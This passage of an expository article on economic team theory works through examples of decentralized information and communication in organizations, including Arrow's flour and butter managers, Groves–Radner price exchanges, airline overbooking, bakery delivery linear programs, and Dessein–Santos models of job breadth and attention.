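(1 − x*)² = ½(1 − x*),

which gives x* = 1/2. (The equation also holds at x = 1, but that is the end of the range, where both sides are zero, and it does not give the maximum.) A manager with 0.3 contributes all of it, and a manager with 0.8 contributes 0.5 and keeps 0.3.

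Checking the managers' rules one at a time would not have identified this ceiling. If the butter manager uses any ceiling between 0 and 3/4, the flour manager's best reply is to use the same one. Any flour contributed above that ceiling is wasted, and contributing less gives up output that is worth having on average. So every common ceiling from 0 to 3/4 is person-by-person optimal, including 0, where neither manager contributes anything. Radner's theorem does not exclude these plans because it requires a differentiable payoff, and the payoff here depends on the smaller of the two contributions, which has a kink where they are equal.

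As with the factories, only a joint change helps. For example, if both ceilings are 3/4, each manager has more than the ceiling with probability 1/4. Raising both ceilings slightly would add to output with probability 1/16 but reduce the value of private use by 1/8 per unit, so they should lower both.

### The most that communication could be worth

With the ceiling at 1/2, each manager contributes 3/8 on average and keeps 1/8. The units kept by both managers are worth 1/16 in total, on average. Average output is 7/24, the integral from t = 0 to 1/2 of (1 − t)², which is the probability that both managers have more than t. The expected payoff is therefore 7/24 + 1/16, or about 0.354. Similar calculations give the other payoffs in the table.

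| Plan | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Put everything to private use | 0.250 |
| Contribute everything | 0.333 |
| Contribute up to 1/2 | 0.354 |
| Contribute the smaller stock (full information) | 0.417 |

The last two payoffs differ by 1/16, or about 0.063. No exchange of messages between the managers can be worth more than that, because messages can at most give them full information. If two phone calls would cost 0.07 in all, the team should use the ceiling and make no calls.

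Suppose the flour manager reports the flour stock to the butter manager before they act. The butter manager then knows how much flour is coming and never contributes more butter than that. The flour manager can contribute more freely, since only flour can now go to waste, and the best ceiling for flour rises to 2/3. This first call raises the expected payoff by about 0.025, to about 0.380. A return call reporting the butter stock would add another 0.037. The second call is worth more than the first because the flour manager still doesn't know the butter stock after one call. In the factory example the second call was worth nothing, and for the shops with unrelated conditions it was worth as much as the first.

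Arrow also considers partial reports. Each manager sends a signal about the local stock to a centre, which works out the ceiling from the revised probabilities and sends it back. If each manager reports only whether the stock is above or below 1/2, the best ceiling is 3/4 when both are above, 1/4 when both are below, and 1/3 when they differ. The expected payoff is again about 0.380. The two yes-or-no answers add slightly more to the payoff than one exact figure from one manager, and about two fifths of what full information would add. Arrow found no general formula for such gains, though they are easy to compute case by case, and called the choice of signals an important but difficult problem. *Approximating Optimal Welfare in Complementary Allocation under Decentralized Information* (2026) studies a related question, in which agencies that each observe one part of the problem send a single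 threshold message to a central clearing rule.

### Prices, planning and the cost of messages

Arrow used the example to contrast team theory with an older line of economics, which he traced from Adam Smith's invisible hand through Léon Walras and Vilfredo Pareto to Oskar Lange and Leonid Hurwicz. Much of that work arose from the dispute over whether a socialist economy could plan rationally, the subject of Jacob Marschak's first paper. Enrico Barone proposed a procedure that Lange and Abba Lerner later developed into a model of "market socialism". In this model, a central board announces trial prices, and each enterprise reports the inputs that would maximize its profit at those prices. The board raises the price of anything in short supply, lowers the price of anything in surplus, and repeats the process until demand matches supply.

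Economists concluded from this procedure that a competitive capitalist economy and a decentralized socialist economy using prices are equivalent. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985) calls this the Lange–Lerner–Taylor theorem and argues that the models behind it left out the most important differences between the systems, including who gathers which information and who passes it to whom.

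The older procedures economize on messages but continue exchanging them until the allocation is fully optimal. Arrow observes that this makes sense only if messages cost something, but so little that saving them could never justify a worse allocation. In team theory, the amount of communication is fixed, and the problem is to find the best decisions possible with it. Team theory also uses more prior knowledge. A price-adjustment procedure typically assumes nothing about how likely different supplies are, whereas the ceiling of 1/2 comes directly from those probabilities. In the older procedures, the enterprises provide information and the centre ultimately decides, while Arrow's managers make decisions that nobody else could make for them.

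In the flour and butter example, the standard procedures offer no saving. The stocks do not depend on prices, so each manager would offer the whole stock at the first announced price, and everyone's supply would be public after one round. A planner who adjusted quantities would need to know the stocks from the start.

Thomas Marschak describes a firm in which several managers run activities that use shared resources and an allocator knows how much of each resource is available. The price procedure ends with a message that lists a price for each resource and the amount of it allocated to each manager. With three managers and two resources, that is eight numbers. No sufficiently smooth procedure that always finds the most profitable allocation can end with a shorter message. (Without the smoothness condition, a procedure could encode eight numbers in the digits of one.) But this result counts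 only the final message, and it may take many rounds of trial prices to reach it. Varaiya wrote in 1972 that the market-like procedures had not dealt with uncertainty in any interesting way either.

### One exchange of prices and demands

Groves and Radner asked what happens if the Lange–Lerner procedure stops after one round. In the simplest version of their model, the members are n enterprise managers and a resource manager. The resource manager sees the total supply K and divides it into amounts k₁, …, kₙ. Each enterprise manager chooses a production technique, represented by a number tᵢ, and sees two numbers, gᵢ and hᵢ, that describe local conditions. The common payoff is total output, and with equal weights enterprise i's output is

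2gᵢkᵢ + 2hᵢtᵢ − kᵢ² − tᵢ² − 2qkᵢtᵢ.

The number q, between −1 and 1, describes how the resource and the technique affect each other's usefulness. All quantities are deviations from their averages, so a negative kᵢ means a below-average allocation.

For communication, the resource manager announces a price that reveals K, and each enterprise manager replies with the amount that would maximize profit at that price. At a price p, this demand is

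(bᵢ − p/2)/(1 − q²), where bᵢ = gᵢ − qhᵢ.

The resource manager knows p and q and can work out bᵢ from the demand, but cannot recover gᵢ and hᵢ separately. Groves and Radner compare this with a fuller exchange in which each enterprise manager reports both numbers. The fuller reports turn out to be worth nothing extra. Even when the resource manager has them, the best allocation is

kᵢ = K/n + (bᵢ − b̄)/(1 − q²(n − 1)/n),

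where b̄ is the average of all the bᵢ. Each enterprise gets an equal share, adjusted for how far its bᵢ differs from the average. Since this rule uses only the bᵢ, the resource manager can follow it after hearing the demands alone. Groves and Radner prove the same result for any number of resources and local decisions, and for enterprises that differ from one another.

One exchange still falls short of complete communication, in which everyone learns everything. An enterprise manager must choose a technique without knowing b̄, and therefore without knowing exactly how much of the resource will arrive. If the enterprises reported first and the resource manager then replied, the reply could give them the missing information, and in this model the result would be as good as complete communication. Groves and Radner exclude that order because they want to study a limited exchange.

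The shortfall matters less as the team grows. The table shows how much each kind of communication adds to expected output, compared with no communication, when q² = 1/2, each bᵢ has variance 1, and the total supply never varies.

| Enterprises | One exchange | Complete communication | Shortfall | Shortfall per enterprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 16.36 | 18 | 1.64 | 0.16 |
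| 100 | 196.04 | 198 | 1.96 | 0.02 |

The total shortfall never exceeds 2, while the value of the exchange grows roughly in proportion to the number of enterprises. With many enterprises, high and low values of bᵢ largely cancel out, so b̄ stays close to zero and each manager can predict the allocation almost exactly.

The best decisions do not maximize each enterprise's profit at any price common to all of them, so these results do not vindicate the price system. With q² = 1/2, an enterprise manager who took the price as given would plan on 2 more units of the resource for each one-unit increase in bᵢ. Under the best team rule, the manager should expect only 2/3 of a unit more if there are two enterprises, and 1.64 units more if there are ten. Changing a common price shifts every enterprise's planned quantity by the same amount but leaves the response to bᵢ at 2, so no such price can lead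 the managers to the right techniques. Groves showed separately that self-interested managers would have a reason to follow the team's rules if their profits were suitably redefined, with charges that depend on the quantity delivered.

The results depend heavily on output being quadratic. This makes the best rules linear, which is why a single number from each enterprise is enough. For other forms, Groves obtained only approximate versions of the results. The model also assumes that local conditions are independent across enterprises and of the total supply. It allows negative deliveries of a resource, which are impossible in practice, and this is harmless only if the rules seldom prescribe them.

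### Large teams

Arrow and Radner (1979), in *Allocation of Resources in Large Teams*, studied the effect of size in a team with many production processes. The output of each process depends on the resources it receives, its manager's local decision and a random parameter. They compared two patterns of communication. In both, the resource manager allocates resources with full information. In the first pattern the process managers know only their local information when they make their own decisions, and in the second they know everything. Arrow and Radner proved that as the team grows, the second pattern's advantage in expected output per process shrinks towards zero.

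The criterion is output per process, and the shortfall per process can fall to zero even when the total shortfall does not, as the table for Groves and Radner's model shows. A firm deciding whether to connect all its managers would still compare the total shortfall with the cost of the connections. That cost would normally rise with the number of managers, which strengthens the case against connecting them.

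Besides some regularity conditions, the theorem requires the parameters of the processes to be independent and identically distributed. The reasoning depends on independence. If a drought can raise every enterprise's need for water at once, a manager who sees only a high local need cannot tell whether the other enterprises also need more water, in which case little extra will arrive, or whether the need is purely local. Adding enterprises does not resolve this doubt, so the shortfall per enterprise may not disappear.

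It also matters that the outputs of the processes add up. In Arrow's example they do not, because the scarcest stock limits production for everyone. Suppose the stocks are still uniform on 0 to 1 and the total value of the private uses is still 1/2, but divided among more managers. The ceiling rule then achieves about 62 per cent of the gain that full information offers over putting everything to private use when there are two managers, about 36 per cent when there are ten, and a share approaching 31 per cent as their number grows without limit. With many managers, the average stock is easy to predict, but the size of the smallest stock remains uncertain relative to its expected size.

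When total output is the sum of the firms' outputs, even less communication may be enough. In *Efficiency of Resource Allocation by Uninformed Demand*, Groves and Hart (1982) let each firm send a single demand based only on local information, without hearing a price first. Firms receive exactly what they ask for until the resources run out, and the rest receive nothing. If the firms calculate their demands appropriately, then as their number grows, output per firm still approaches the best that any exchange of information could achieve. Under stronger convexity conditions, this also holds for demands that maximize profit at suitable prices, even though those prices generally do not balance supply and demand.

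Goods that cannot be divided may require several rounds of communication. Dobzinski, Nisan and Oren (2013), in *Economic Efficiency Requires Interaction*, studied how to allocate separate items among bidders who each know only their own valuations. They saw their work as formalizing Friedrich Hayek's argument that markets transmit dispersed information better than central planners can. In the two kinds of market they examined, a nearly efficient allocation takes exponentially more communication with one round of simultaneous messages than with even a modest amount of back-and-forth. In one of these markets, a bundle is never worth more to a bidder than its parts are worth separately, and a number of rounds proportional to the logarithm of the number of items is enough. Assadi (2017), in *Combinatorial Auctions Do Need Modest Interaction*, proved that nearly that many rounds are necessary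 if messages are to stay reasonably short. These results concern what a procedure can guarantee, whereas Groves and Radner measure average performance under known probabilities, so one exchange can be nearly enough for their enterprises but far too little for the bidders.

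## Airline bookings, a sales force and a sugar plantation

Arrow, Groves and Radner invented their resource managers to keep the mathematics simple. The two applied papers that Varaiya found in 1972 began with real organizations, one with an airline's booking agents and the other with a bakery's delivery drivers.

### Seats sold through many agents

Beckmann (1958), in *Decision and team problems in airline reservations*, studied a flight with a fixed number of seats, which many agents sell and which are worthless once the plane leaves. The agents are the team members. Each decides whether to accept a booking and sees the local customers but not those who go to other agents. The state of the world consists of all booking requests, late cancellations, no-shows and standby passengers. The common objective is the airline's earnings, and the reservations system determines what the agents communicate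 about their sales.

The airline first needs a limit on total sales. It can sell more seats than the plane has, because some passengers will cancel or not show up, but it may then have to turn people away. Beckmann worked out the best limit for an airline that knows the probability distributions of cancellations, no-shows and standby passengers. He calculated an example with gamma distributions, a family of skewed curves that fitted the airline data adequately.

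A simplified version shows what the limit depends on. Suppose every passenger who flies pays a fare f, and turning away a booked passenger costs b. Let k be the number of bookings beyond the plane's capacity, N the number of cancellations and no-shows, and S the number of standby passengers. One more booking fills a seat that would have stayed empty if N − S is greater than k. It forces the airline to turn a booked passenger away if N is k or less. In between, the new passenger only takes a seat that a standby passenger would have paid for. The airline should therefore keep raising k as long as

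f · Prob(N − S > k) > b · Prob(N ≤ k).

If N is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, and b equals the fare, the airline should overbook by two seats when there are never any standby passengers. If two standby passengers are always waiting, it should overbook by only one, because a seat is less likely to go empty.

The agents' combined bookings also have to stay within the limit. The prevailing system in the 1950s, called "sell and record", was centralized. Beckmann compared it with a decentralized system of quotas and used a simplified model to find conditions under which quotas are just as efficient.

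Suppose two offices can sell four more seats between them, and each has one, two or three customers with equal probability, independently of the other. With a quota of two seats each, the offices sell 3⅓ seats on average. If a central record lets either office sell until the total reaches four, they sell 3 5/9. The quotas lose a sale only when one office has three customers and the other has one, which happens with probability 2/9. The central record is therefore worth 2/9 of a fare per flight, before its cost. It would be worth nothing if each office always had at least two customers, or if both always had the same number, because each could then work out the other's demand, as with the two shops.

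Airlines still divide up such decisions. Hortaçsu, Natan and colleagues (2021), in *Organizational Structure and Pricing*, used data from a large US airline where several departments each control part of pricing. The airline's prices differed significantly from those that would maximize its profit over time, but they made sense as a "second best" given the decisions each department controlled. Arrow's flour manager would look just as mistaken to someone who knew both stocks. But the departments may not be a team in the theory's sense, since departments with separate targets could also set prices that look wrong for the airline as a whole.

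### Bread left on consignment

In *Some Team Models of a Sales Organization*, McGuire (1961) tried to apply the theory to the sales force of a typical wholesale bakery. Because the theory is meant to prescribe exact decisions, McGuire chose a simple subject that was easy to put into numbers, accepting the risk that the results would interest few people.

The team members are drivers who also act as salesmen. Each driver visits the same grocery stores every day and decides how much bread to leave on consignment, which means the store pays only for what it sells. At the end of the day, the driver returns to the plant and orders bread for the next day. Drivers see their own stores, and the state of the world includes customers' demand for bread at every store. The shared aim is to supply the regular customers properly with a single product. McGuire left out advertising, prices, product design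 and the search for new customers.

In McGuire's models, one bakery's organization differs from another's only in how the drivers communicate to form their orders jointly. The bakery needs team theory only if the orders affect one another, for example because the drivers share an oven. Otherwise, each driver faces a separate problem.

### Turning the search for rules into a linear program

The cost of overworking an oven may be zero up to some number of trays and then rise by the same amount for every extra tray. This cost is not quadratic, and Radner developed a method for payoffs like it, which consist of straight-line pieces. His publication list includes a first paper on "the linear team" from a 1955 symposium. *The Application of Linear Programming to Team Decision Problems* (Radner 1959) uses an example to show how to find the best decision rules.

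A linear program maximizes a sum of variables, each multiplied by a fixed number, subject to limits on other sums of the same form. Standard computer methods can solve very large linear programs. The unknowns in a team problem are functions, the rules that set each member's decision for each possible observation. If a member can observe only a few different things, that member's rule is a short list of numbers, one for each possible observation, and these numbers can serve as variables in a linear program.

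In an example with invented numbers, a bakery has two drivers. Each driver learns in the evening whether the stores on their own route will want 10 or 20 trays the next day. Both amounts are equally likely, and demand on one route is independent of demand on the other. Every tray earns 2. The oven can bake 30 trays in a normal shift, and each tray beyond that costs an extra 5 in overtime. A driver never orders more than the stores want, and the drivers do not talk before ordering.

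There are four decision variables. Let L₁ and H₁ be driver 1's orders after learning that demand is low or high, and let L₂ and H₂ be driver 2's. There are also four overtime variables, one for each state of the world, such as t_HL when demand is high on route 1 and low on route 2. The program is to maximize

L₁ + H₁ + L₂ + H₂ − (5/4)(t_LL + t_LH + t_HL + t_HH)

subject to

- t_LL ≥ L₁ + L₂ − 30
- t_LH ≥ L₁ + H₂ − 30
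- t_HL ≥ H₁ + L₂ − 30
- t_HH ≥ H₁ + H₂ − 30

with no variable negative, L₁ and L₂ at most 10, and H₁ and H₂ at most 20. Each order has a coefficient of 1 because a tray earns 2 and the driver places that order half the time. Each overtime variable has a coefficient of 5/4 because each state has probability 1/4.

The overtime variables account for the bend in the cost. The constraints only require overtime to be at least the excess over 30 trays. Overtime reduces profit, so the best solution never includes more than necessary, and each t equals the excess if there is one and zero otherwise.

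H₁ appears in both the third and fourth lines because driver 1 places the same order whether demand on the other route is low or high. Using the same variable in both lines enforces informational feasibility without a separate constraint. Giving driver 1 a different variable for each case would mean that the driver could see demand on the other route.

In the best solution, each driver orders 10 trays when demand is low, and their two high-demand orders add up to 30, such as 15 each or 20 and 10. Expected profit is 50. Each extra tray on a high-demand order would earn 2 half the time, or 1 on average, but would cost 5 in overtime a quarter of the time, or 1.25 on average. If overtime cost less than 4 a tray, both drivers should order the full 20 when demand is high. The best rule changes abruptly as the overtime cost passes 4, whereas the shop managers' response changed smoothly with c.

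If driver 1 phones driver 2 before they order, H₂ splits into two variables in the program, one for each report driver 1 might make. Driver 1 can then always order what the stores want, and driver 2 orders 20 when only route 2 has high demand but 10 when both routes do. Expected profit rises to 55, so the call is worth 5 a day. A return call would add no profit, because the drivers already do as well as they could with full information.

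The method would also keep the flour and butter managers from stopping at a common ceiling of zero, because it can change all the rules at once. Their payoff consists of straight-line pieces too, so a linear program could find their best contributions if each stock could take only a few values.

Linear programming has two limitations. It requires decisions to be divisible, so the solution for the factory managers might be to run half a factory. The number of states can also grow quickly. If ten members each make one of ten possible observations, they need only 100 decision variables, but their observations can combine in ten billion ways, and each combination may need its own overtime variable.

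Kriebel kept to quadratic payoffs and connected them with decision rules that economists and management scientists had already worked out for production planning, which they called aggregate planning. Kriebel's numerical example came from a well-known model for scheduling production and employment in a paint factory. Such models provided a cost function that other researchers had already written down, which applications of team theory often lacked.

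### Sixty executives and a sugar plantation

All this work calculates what a team should do. In *Descriptive Aspects of Team Theory* (1974), MacCrimmon tested whether people find the same answers unaided. He asked sixty executives from business and government to recommend the best information system for a hypothetical sugar plantation.

The plantation's team members were its decision centres, whose decisions affected one another's results. The executives had to decide what the centres should observe about the plantation's uncertain conditions, what they should communicate to one another and how they should act. Observation and communication cost money, and the common objective was to maximise expected profit after these costs. According to Kriebel and Moore's *Economics and Management Information Systems* (1980), the two central questions in designing any management information system are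 what to observe and what to communicate.

Six of the sixty executives recommended the team-optimal design. Few made any calculations. Most relied on rules of thumb about observing, communicating and deciding, which MacCrimmon thought representative of how people behave in real situations. These rules were inefficient and sometimes contradicted one another.

MacCrimmon found that the designs provided too little information in two ways and too much in three. The opening example of two factories can illustrate all five. In that example, the best plan without a phone call earned 6 a week, and one call raised that to 7. Suppose a call costs 0.5, except in the third row, where it costs 1.5.

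| Mistake in the design | The same mistake at the factories | Profit | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| A centre relies on information that never reaches it | North stays idle when its cost is high. South waits for a call before running, but nobody has arranged one | 4 | 6.5 |
| The centres observe or communicate too little | North always runs, and the firm does without the call | 6 | 6.5 |
| The information improves decisions by less than it costs | The firm pays 1.5 for the call | 5.5 | 6 |
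| Using the information lowers profit even before its cost | Without a call, each manager runs only when the local cost is low | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| Nobody uses the information | South also phones north | 6 | 6.5 |

In the first row, north is right to stay idle at a high cost if south will take over, and south is right to wait if north will call. The mistake is to combine this decision rule with a communication plan that does not support it, which makes the rule informationally infeasible. A designer will not notice the problem if they consider the decision rule and the communication plan separately.

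The fourth row is consistent with the principle that extra information never lowers a team's best payoff, because these managers are not using the best decision rules for what they know.

*Modeling Team Processes* reports a similar effect in a computer simulation of teams making financial decisions. In several situations, giving more information to the programs that represented team members made the team perform worse. The result applies to the rules those programs followed for using information, and better rules might have removed the harm. Still, a firm that installs a new reporting system without changing how its managers decide may lose money, even if the reports are free.

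### What the plantation study can show

Team theory is a way to work out which rules are best, given a team's objective and beliefs. The 54 executives who recommended something else were mistaken about the best design, and their mistakes don't refute the theory. The mistakes do count against using it to predict how organizations arrange their communication, at least when executives design those arrangements by judgement alone. They are also a reason to do the calculations, since experienced people missed the best design nine times out of ten.

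Kriebel and Moore describe a model that also suggests a sensible-looking information system can fail. Subordinates submit bids to their superior for the resources they want, but the organization never solves its overall problem unless the subordinates can also send other kinds of messages.

The success rate of ten per cent does not measure how much the mistakes cost. A design with one unnecessary message may earn almost as much as the best one, while a centre that waits for a report nobody sends can lose a great deal. The executives also never had to use their designs. Managers on a real plantation would notice if a report never arrived, and might correct the worst errors within a season. Reports that nobody uses would probably last longer, because they do not interrupt the work.

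The executives also designed the plan rather than acting as members of a team. The study therefore tests whether one person can plan for several people with different information, but not whether those people would follow the plan. Testing whether they would requires an experiment in which several participants see different things and receive the same payoff.

*The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (2020) reports an experiment that comes close to studying a team. In it, 714 online participants and two classes of Danish university students played a coordination game with imperfect information, in which each tried to make the same choice as a "colleague". The participants also estimated how certain they were that the choices matched, and their payoffs depended on those estimates. They were therefore not quite a team, because two people who made the same choice could earn different amounts.

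Experimenters must also create the shared beliefs that the theory assumes. *Dynamic investment and coordination in teams* (2026) reports a coordination experiment with 606 students at Purdue University. The researchers told the students that everyone would receive the same instructions and that nobody would deceive them. Each student then knew the rules and knew that the others had read them, which a manager in a real firm can seldom assume.

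## A firm that decides how to divide its work

The executives in the plantation study chose what each existing decision centre would observe and report. A firm can also choose which jobs to create. A worker who handles two related tasks knows the needs of both, so nobody has to send a message about them. The division of work therefore helps determine the information structure. In *Adaptive Organizations*, Dessein and Santos (2006) built a team model in which the firm decides how many tasks to give each worker.

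One of their examples is a software company that builds a large system out of separate parts, such as the part that handles network access. Suppose there are n parts, or tasks. The members of the team are the workers, who each take charge of t tasks. For each task i, the worker in charge sees a local condition xᵢ, such as an unusual need of the customer. The conditions are independent, with mean 0 and variance σ². The worker then makes several decisions for the task: a primary action, which should fit xᵢ, and n − 1 complementary actions, which should each fit the primary action of another task. Before acting, the workers tell one another their local conditions, but each message gets through only with probability p and is otherwise pure noise. The common objective is to minimize the expected total cost, to which task i contributes

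φ(aᵢ − xᵢ)² + β Σⱼ(aⱼᵢ − aᵢ)² + h(t).

Here aᵢ is the primary action of task i, and aⱼᵢ is the action that the worker on task j takes to fit aᵢ. The sum covers only tasks that belong to other workers, because a worker can always fit their own tasks together. φ is the weight on adapting to local conditions, and β is the weight on coordinating with other tasks. The labour cost h(t) rises with t, because specialists work faster.

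### How far a worker should adapt

Suppose the worker on task i uses the rule aᵢ = k·xᵢ. Workers who understand the message about xᵢ can match this action exactly. The others choose its average value, 0, and miss by k·xᵢ. There are n − t tasks in other hands, and a share 1 − p of the messages fail, so the expected cost apart from labour is

σ²[φ(1 − k)² + Bk²], where B = β(n − t)(1 − p).

The best response rate is k = φ/(φ + B), which leaves a cost of φσ²(1 − k).

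The firm can limit coordination failures in two ways. It can keep k low, so that workers follow a plan agreed in advance without needing to communicate. Or it can reduce B, by giving each worker more tasks or by improving communication, and then let workers adapt. Broad jobs are useful only in the second case, because workers who follow a fixed plan are predictable to each other however narrow their jobs are.

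Full information would entirely remove the conflict between adapting and coordinating here, but not for the shop managers, because their single price had to serve both purposes. Dessein and Santos also solved a version with one action per task and no communication. Most of the results carry over, but when adaptation becomes important enough, the firm stops trying to coordinate and returns to narrow jobs.

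### Why better communication can lead to broader jobs

Thomas Marschak contrasts two conjectures about how information technology will change firms. In 1958, Leavitt and Whisler conjectured that middle management would fade away and decisions would move to the top. A later conjecture was that managers of individual units would gain authority. Several economists had concluded that cheaper communication should produce more specialization, because it makes specialists easier to coordinate.

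Dessein and Santos found that it can do the opposite. One of their examples has 12 tasks, φ = 3, β = 1, σ² = 2, and a labour cost per task of t/(12 − t). Every worker must have the same number of tasks.

| Chance that a message gets through | Best number of tasks per worker | Response rate k | Cost per task | Cost per task with one task each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.21 | 4.81 | 4.81 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.43 | 3.93 | 3.97 |
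| 0.95 | 1 | 0.85 | 1.02 | 1.02 |

When no message gets through, workers mostly follow the plan, so the firm has little reason to avoid specialization. When half the messages get through, workers adapt more, which causes more trouble for colleagues who miss the message. Broader jobs help because they reduce the number of such colleagues. When nearly every message gets through, little trouble is left to prevent, so specialization is again the better choice.

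In general, better communication strengthens the case for moving from t tasks per worker to some larger number t′ exactly when

φ < β(1 − p)√((n − t)(n − t′)).

In the example, this holds for a move from one task to four until p reaches about 0.68. If t′ = n, the right side is zero, so better communication never strengthens the case for giving all the work to one person, who has no messages to send.

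The direction of the reversal is clear, but the saving is small. At p = 0.5, choosing four tasks instead of one saves about 1 per cent of the cost. The size of the saving depends on the labour cost function, which Dessein and Santos chose for illustration.

The table also shows the effect of making coordination more important, because β and p affect the cost only through β(1 − p). With no communication, raising β from 0.05 to 0.5 and then to 1 moves the firm from one task per worker to four and back to one. Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued that higher coordination costs reduce specialization, as happens in the first step. After the second step, the firm resembles an assembly line, where the tasks depend heavily on one another, each worker has a very narrow job, and management scripts every movement. Dessein and Santos cite a comparison of Japanese and American firms in which greater interdependence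 was associated with more specialization, though the estimate was significant only at the 10 per cent level.

Greater uncertainty, by contrast, favours broader jobs. With p = 0 in the same example, the best number of tasks per worker rises from one when the variance is 2.2 to six when it is just over 2.75. The change is abrupt because broader jobs let workers adapt more, and workers who adapt more gain more from still broader jobs. Firms therefore tend to be either rigid with narrow jobs or flexible with broad ones.

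This tendency becomes stronger if the firm can pay for better communication. In another example, when communication is expensive, the firm gives each worker one task and uses few messages. Once the cost parameter falls below about 1.2, the firm switches to six tasks per worker and complete communication. Jobs become narrower again only when the parameter falls below about 0.9.

Some evidence fits this pattern. Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt found that firms with broad jobs and self-managed teams tended to use more email and computers. A study of 197 work units in an employment agency found that units with more uncertain tasks relied more on meetings and less on rules. These correlations do not establish that uncertainty or easier communication caused the differences in how work was organized.

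### Concentrating attention on a few tasks

Dessein and Santos assume that every message has the same chance of getting through. A firm with limited meeting time can instead decide whose news to discuss. In *Rational Inattention and Organizational Focus* (2016), Dessein, Galeotti and Santos give each worker one task and let the firm divide a total meeting time τ among the tasks. If the firm discusses a task for time s, each other worker learns that task's primary action with probability 1 − e^(−λs), where λ measures how fast people absorb information. Each extra minute on the same task therefore raises this probability by less than the minute before.

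Despite these diminishing returns, giving all the meeting time to one of two equally important tasks can produce a smaller loss than dividing it equally. Suppose φ = 1, β = 4 and σ² = 1. Half the meeting time gives a message a 50 per cent chance of getting through, and all of it gives a 75 per cent chance. With an equal split, each worker responds at a rate of 1/3 and the total loss is 1.33. If all the time goes to the first task, the first worker responds at 1/2 and the second at only 1/5, and the total loss falls to 1.30.

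The gain comes from changing the split of attention and the workers' responses together. A worker who receives more attention can adapt more without confusing colleagues, and the more a worker adapts, the more useful it is to pay attention to them. If both workers respond at 1/3, an equal split is the best use of the time, and given an equal split, 1/3 is the best response. Checking the split and the responses separately would therefore miss the gain, as it did with the factory managers' plan.

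For two equally important tasks, concentrating on one is better exactly when βe^(−λτ/2) > φ. In the example, the left side is 2 and the right side is 1. If half the meeting time were enough to get 80 per cent of messages through, the left side would fall to 0.8, and splitting the time would be better. With more than two equal tasks, the best plan is to divide the time evenly among some of them and ignore the rest. The number of tasks that get time rises with the available attention and the importance of adapting, and falls as the tasks become more interdependent or the firm grows.

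When tasks differ in importance, the firm attends to the most important ones. A task's rank can matter more than the size of the difference in importance, so a worker whose task becomes slightly less important may lose all influence over the others. Dessein and colleagues connect the model to a study of large American firms whose top executive teams nearly doubled in size over recent decades, mainly by adding managers of particular functions. In the model, better communication technology would also enlarge the team, but the model has no hierarchy, and many other things could have enlarged those firms' teams.

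### Who speaks, who listens and who has influence

In these models a designer decides how much everyone communicates. In *Communication and influence*, Calvó-Armengol, de Martí and Prat (2015) instead let each agent choose how much effort to put into speaking to and listening to each of the others. Agent i receives agent j's local condition with two random errors added. Agent j can reduce one error by preparing a clearer report, and agent i can reduce the other by reading it more carefully.

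Their agents are not a team. Agent i minimizes a private loss,

dᵢᵢ(aᵢ − xᵢ)² + Σⱼdᵢⱼ(aᵢ − aⱼ)²,

plus the cost of i's own speaking and listening. One agent may care a great deal about matching another who does not care about matching them. Calvó-Armengol, de Martí and Prat (2011) explain in an earlier draft, also called *Communication and Influence*, that they wanted to see which inefficiencies arise when individuals choose their own communication.

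Suppose agent i gives the message from j weight b, so that an error with variance v adds b²v to the variance of i's action. The error makes i worse at both adapting and coordinating, so it raises i's loss by Dᵢb²v, where Dᵢ is the sum of the weights i places on those two aims. It raises j's loss by only dⱼᵢb²v, so the speaker, j, has less reason than the listener, i, to remove errors. If each unit of precision (the reciprocal of variance) takes κ units of effort, the listener chooses precision b√(Dᵢ/κ) and the speaker chooses b√(dⱼᵢ/κ).

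With three agents and every weight equal to 1, Dᵢ is 3 and dⱼᵢ is 1, so speakers achieve 58 per cent of the precision that listeners do. A planner who minimized the sum of the three losses would count the harm to everyone, 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, and choose a precision of b√(5/κ) for both speaking and listening. With b held fixed, listening is 23 per cent below that level and speaking is 55 per cent below. A firm that wants its employees to communicate like a team may therefore gain more by encouraging them to explain things than by encouraging them to listen.

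Influence also differs from what a team would choose. Calvó-Armengol and colleagues measure an agent's influence by how much a change in that agent's local condition affects the other agents' actions. When coordination matters much more than adaptation, influence is roughly proportional to eigenvector centrality, a score that is high for agents whom other high-scoring agents want to match. Google's PageRank ranks web pages in a similar way.

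In one example, a manager wants to match two subordinates equally, while each subordinate wants to match only the manager. All three have the same total weights and the same small concern for local conditions, and communication takes almost no effort. They all take nearly the same action, which weights each person's local condition by that person's score, 1/2 for the manager and 1/4 for each subordinate. A team that minimized the sum of their losses would also choose nearly the same action for everyone, but would give each condition a weight of 1/3. The manager has more influence because both subordinates want to match the manager, although the manager's information is no more important than theirs.

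The same reasoning applies to cliques, groups of workers with strong ties to one another. As the ties strengthen, members put less effort into talking to outsiders, while outsiders become more eager to listen to them. The clique's influence over outsiders first rises and then falls. The head of a clique in the middle of a hierarchy can have more influence than people higher up.

### Fresh local information or an older, wider view

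Messages so far have been clear or garbled, but always current. Collecting reports from a whole organization takes time, and conditions may change before the reports arrive. Marschak and Radner studied the choice between timely and complete information in their 1972 book. They calculated how delay reduces the value of information when conditions follow a simple autoregressive process, in which today's value is a fixed fraction of yesterday's plus a random shock. They also asked how much information to collect when collecting more takes longer.

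Moeller and Krishnamachari (2026), in *A Theory of Information Architecture for Networked Decisions*, apply this analysis to members of a network who repeatedly minimize a shared quadratic cost. They compare information by the share of the avoidable loss that it removes, where the avoidable loss is the difference in expected cost between knowing nothing and knowing everything. Their main result is that information of age τ removes

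e^(−2τ/T) × (the share it would remove if it were fresh).

The coherence time T measures how slowly conditions change. At a time T after a reading, the best forecast of a condition is about 37 per cent of the value read. The change since the reading is unpredictable, so readings from more places at that earlier date cannot help predict it.

For the two shop managers with c = 1 and unrelated local conditions, local information cut the expected cost from 2 to 1 and full information cut it to 2/3, so fresh local information removes three quarters of the avoidable loss. A complete report of age τ removes a fraction e^(−2τ/T) of that loss, which falls below three quarters once τ exceeds 0.14T. If T is ten weeks, the managers should prefer today's local conditions to a complete report more than about ten days old. If c = 10, so that matching prices matters much more, the complete report remains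 better until it is about 0.88T old, or nearly nine weeks.

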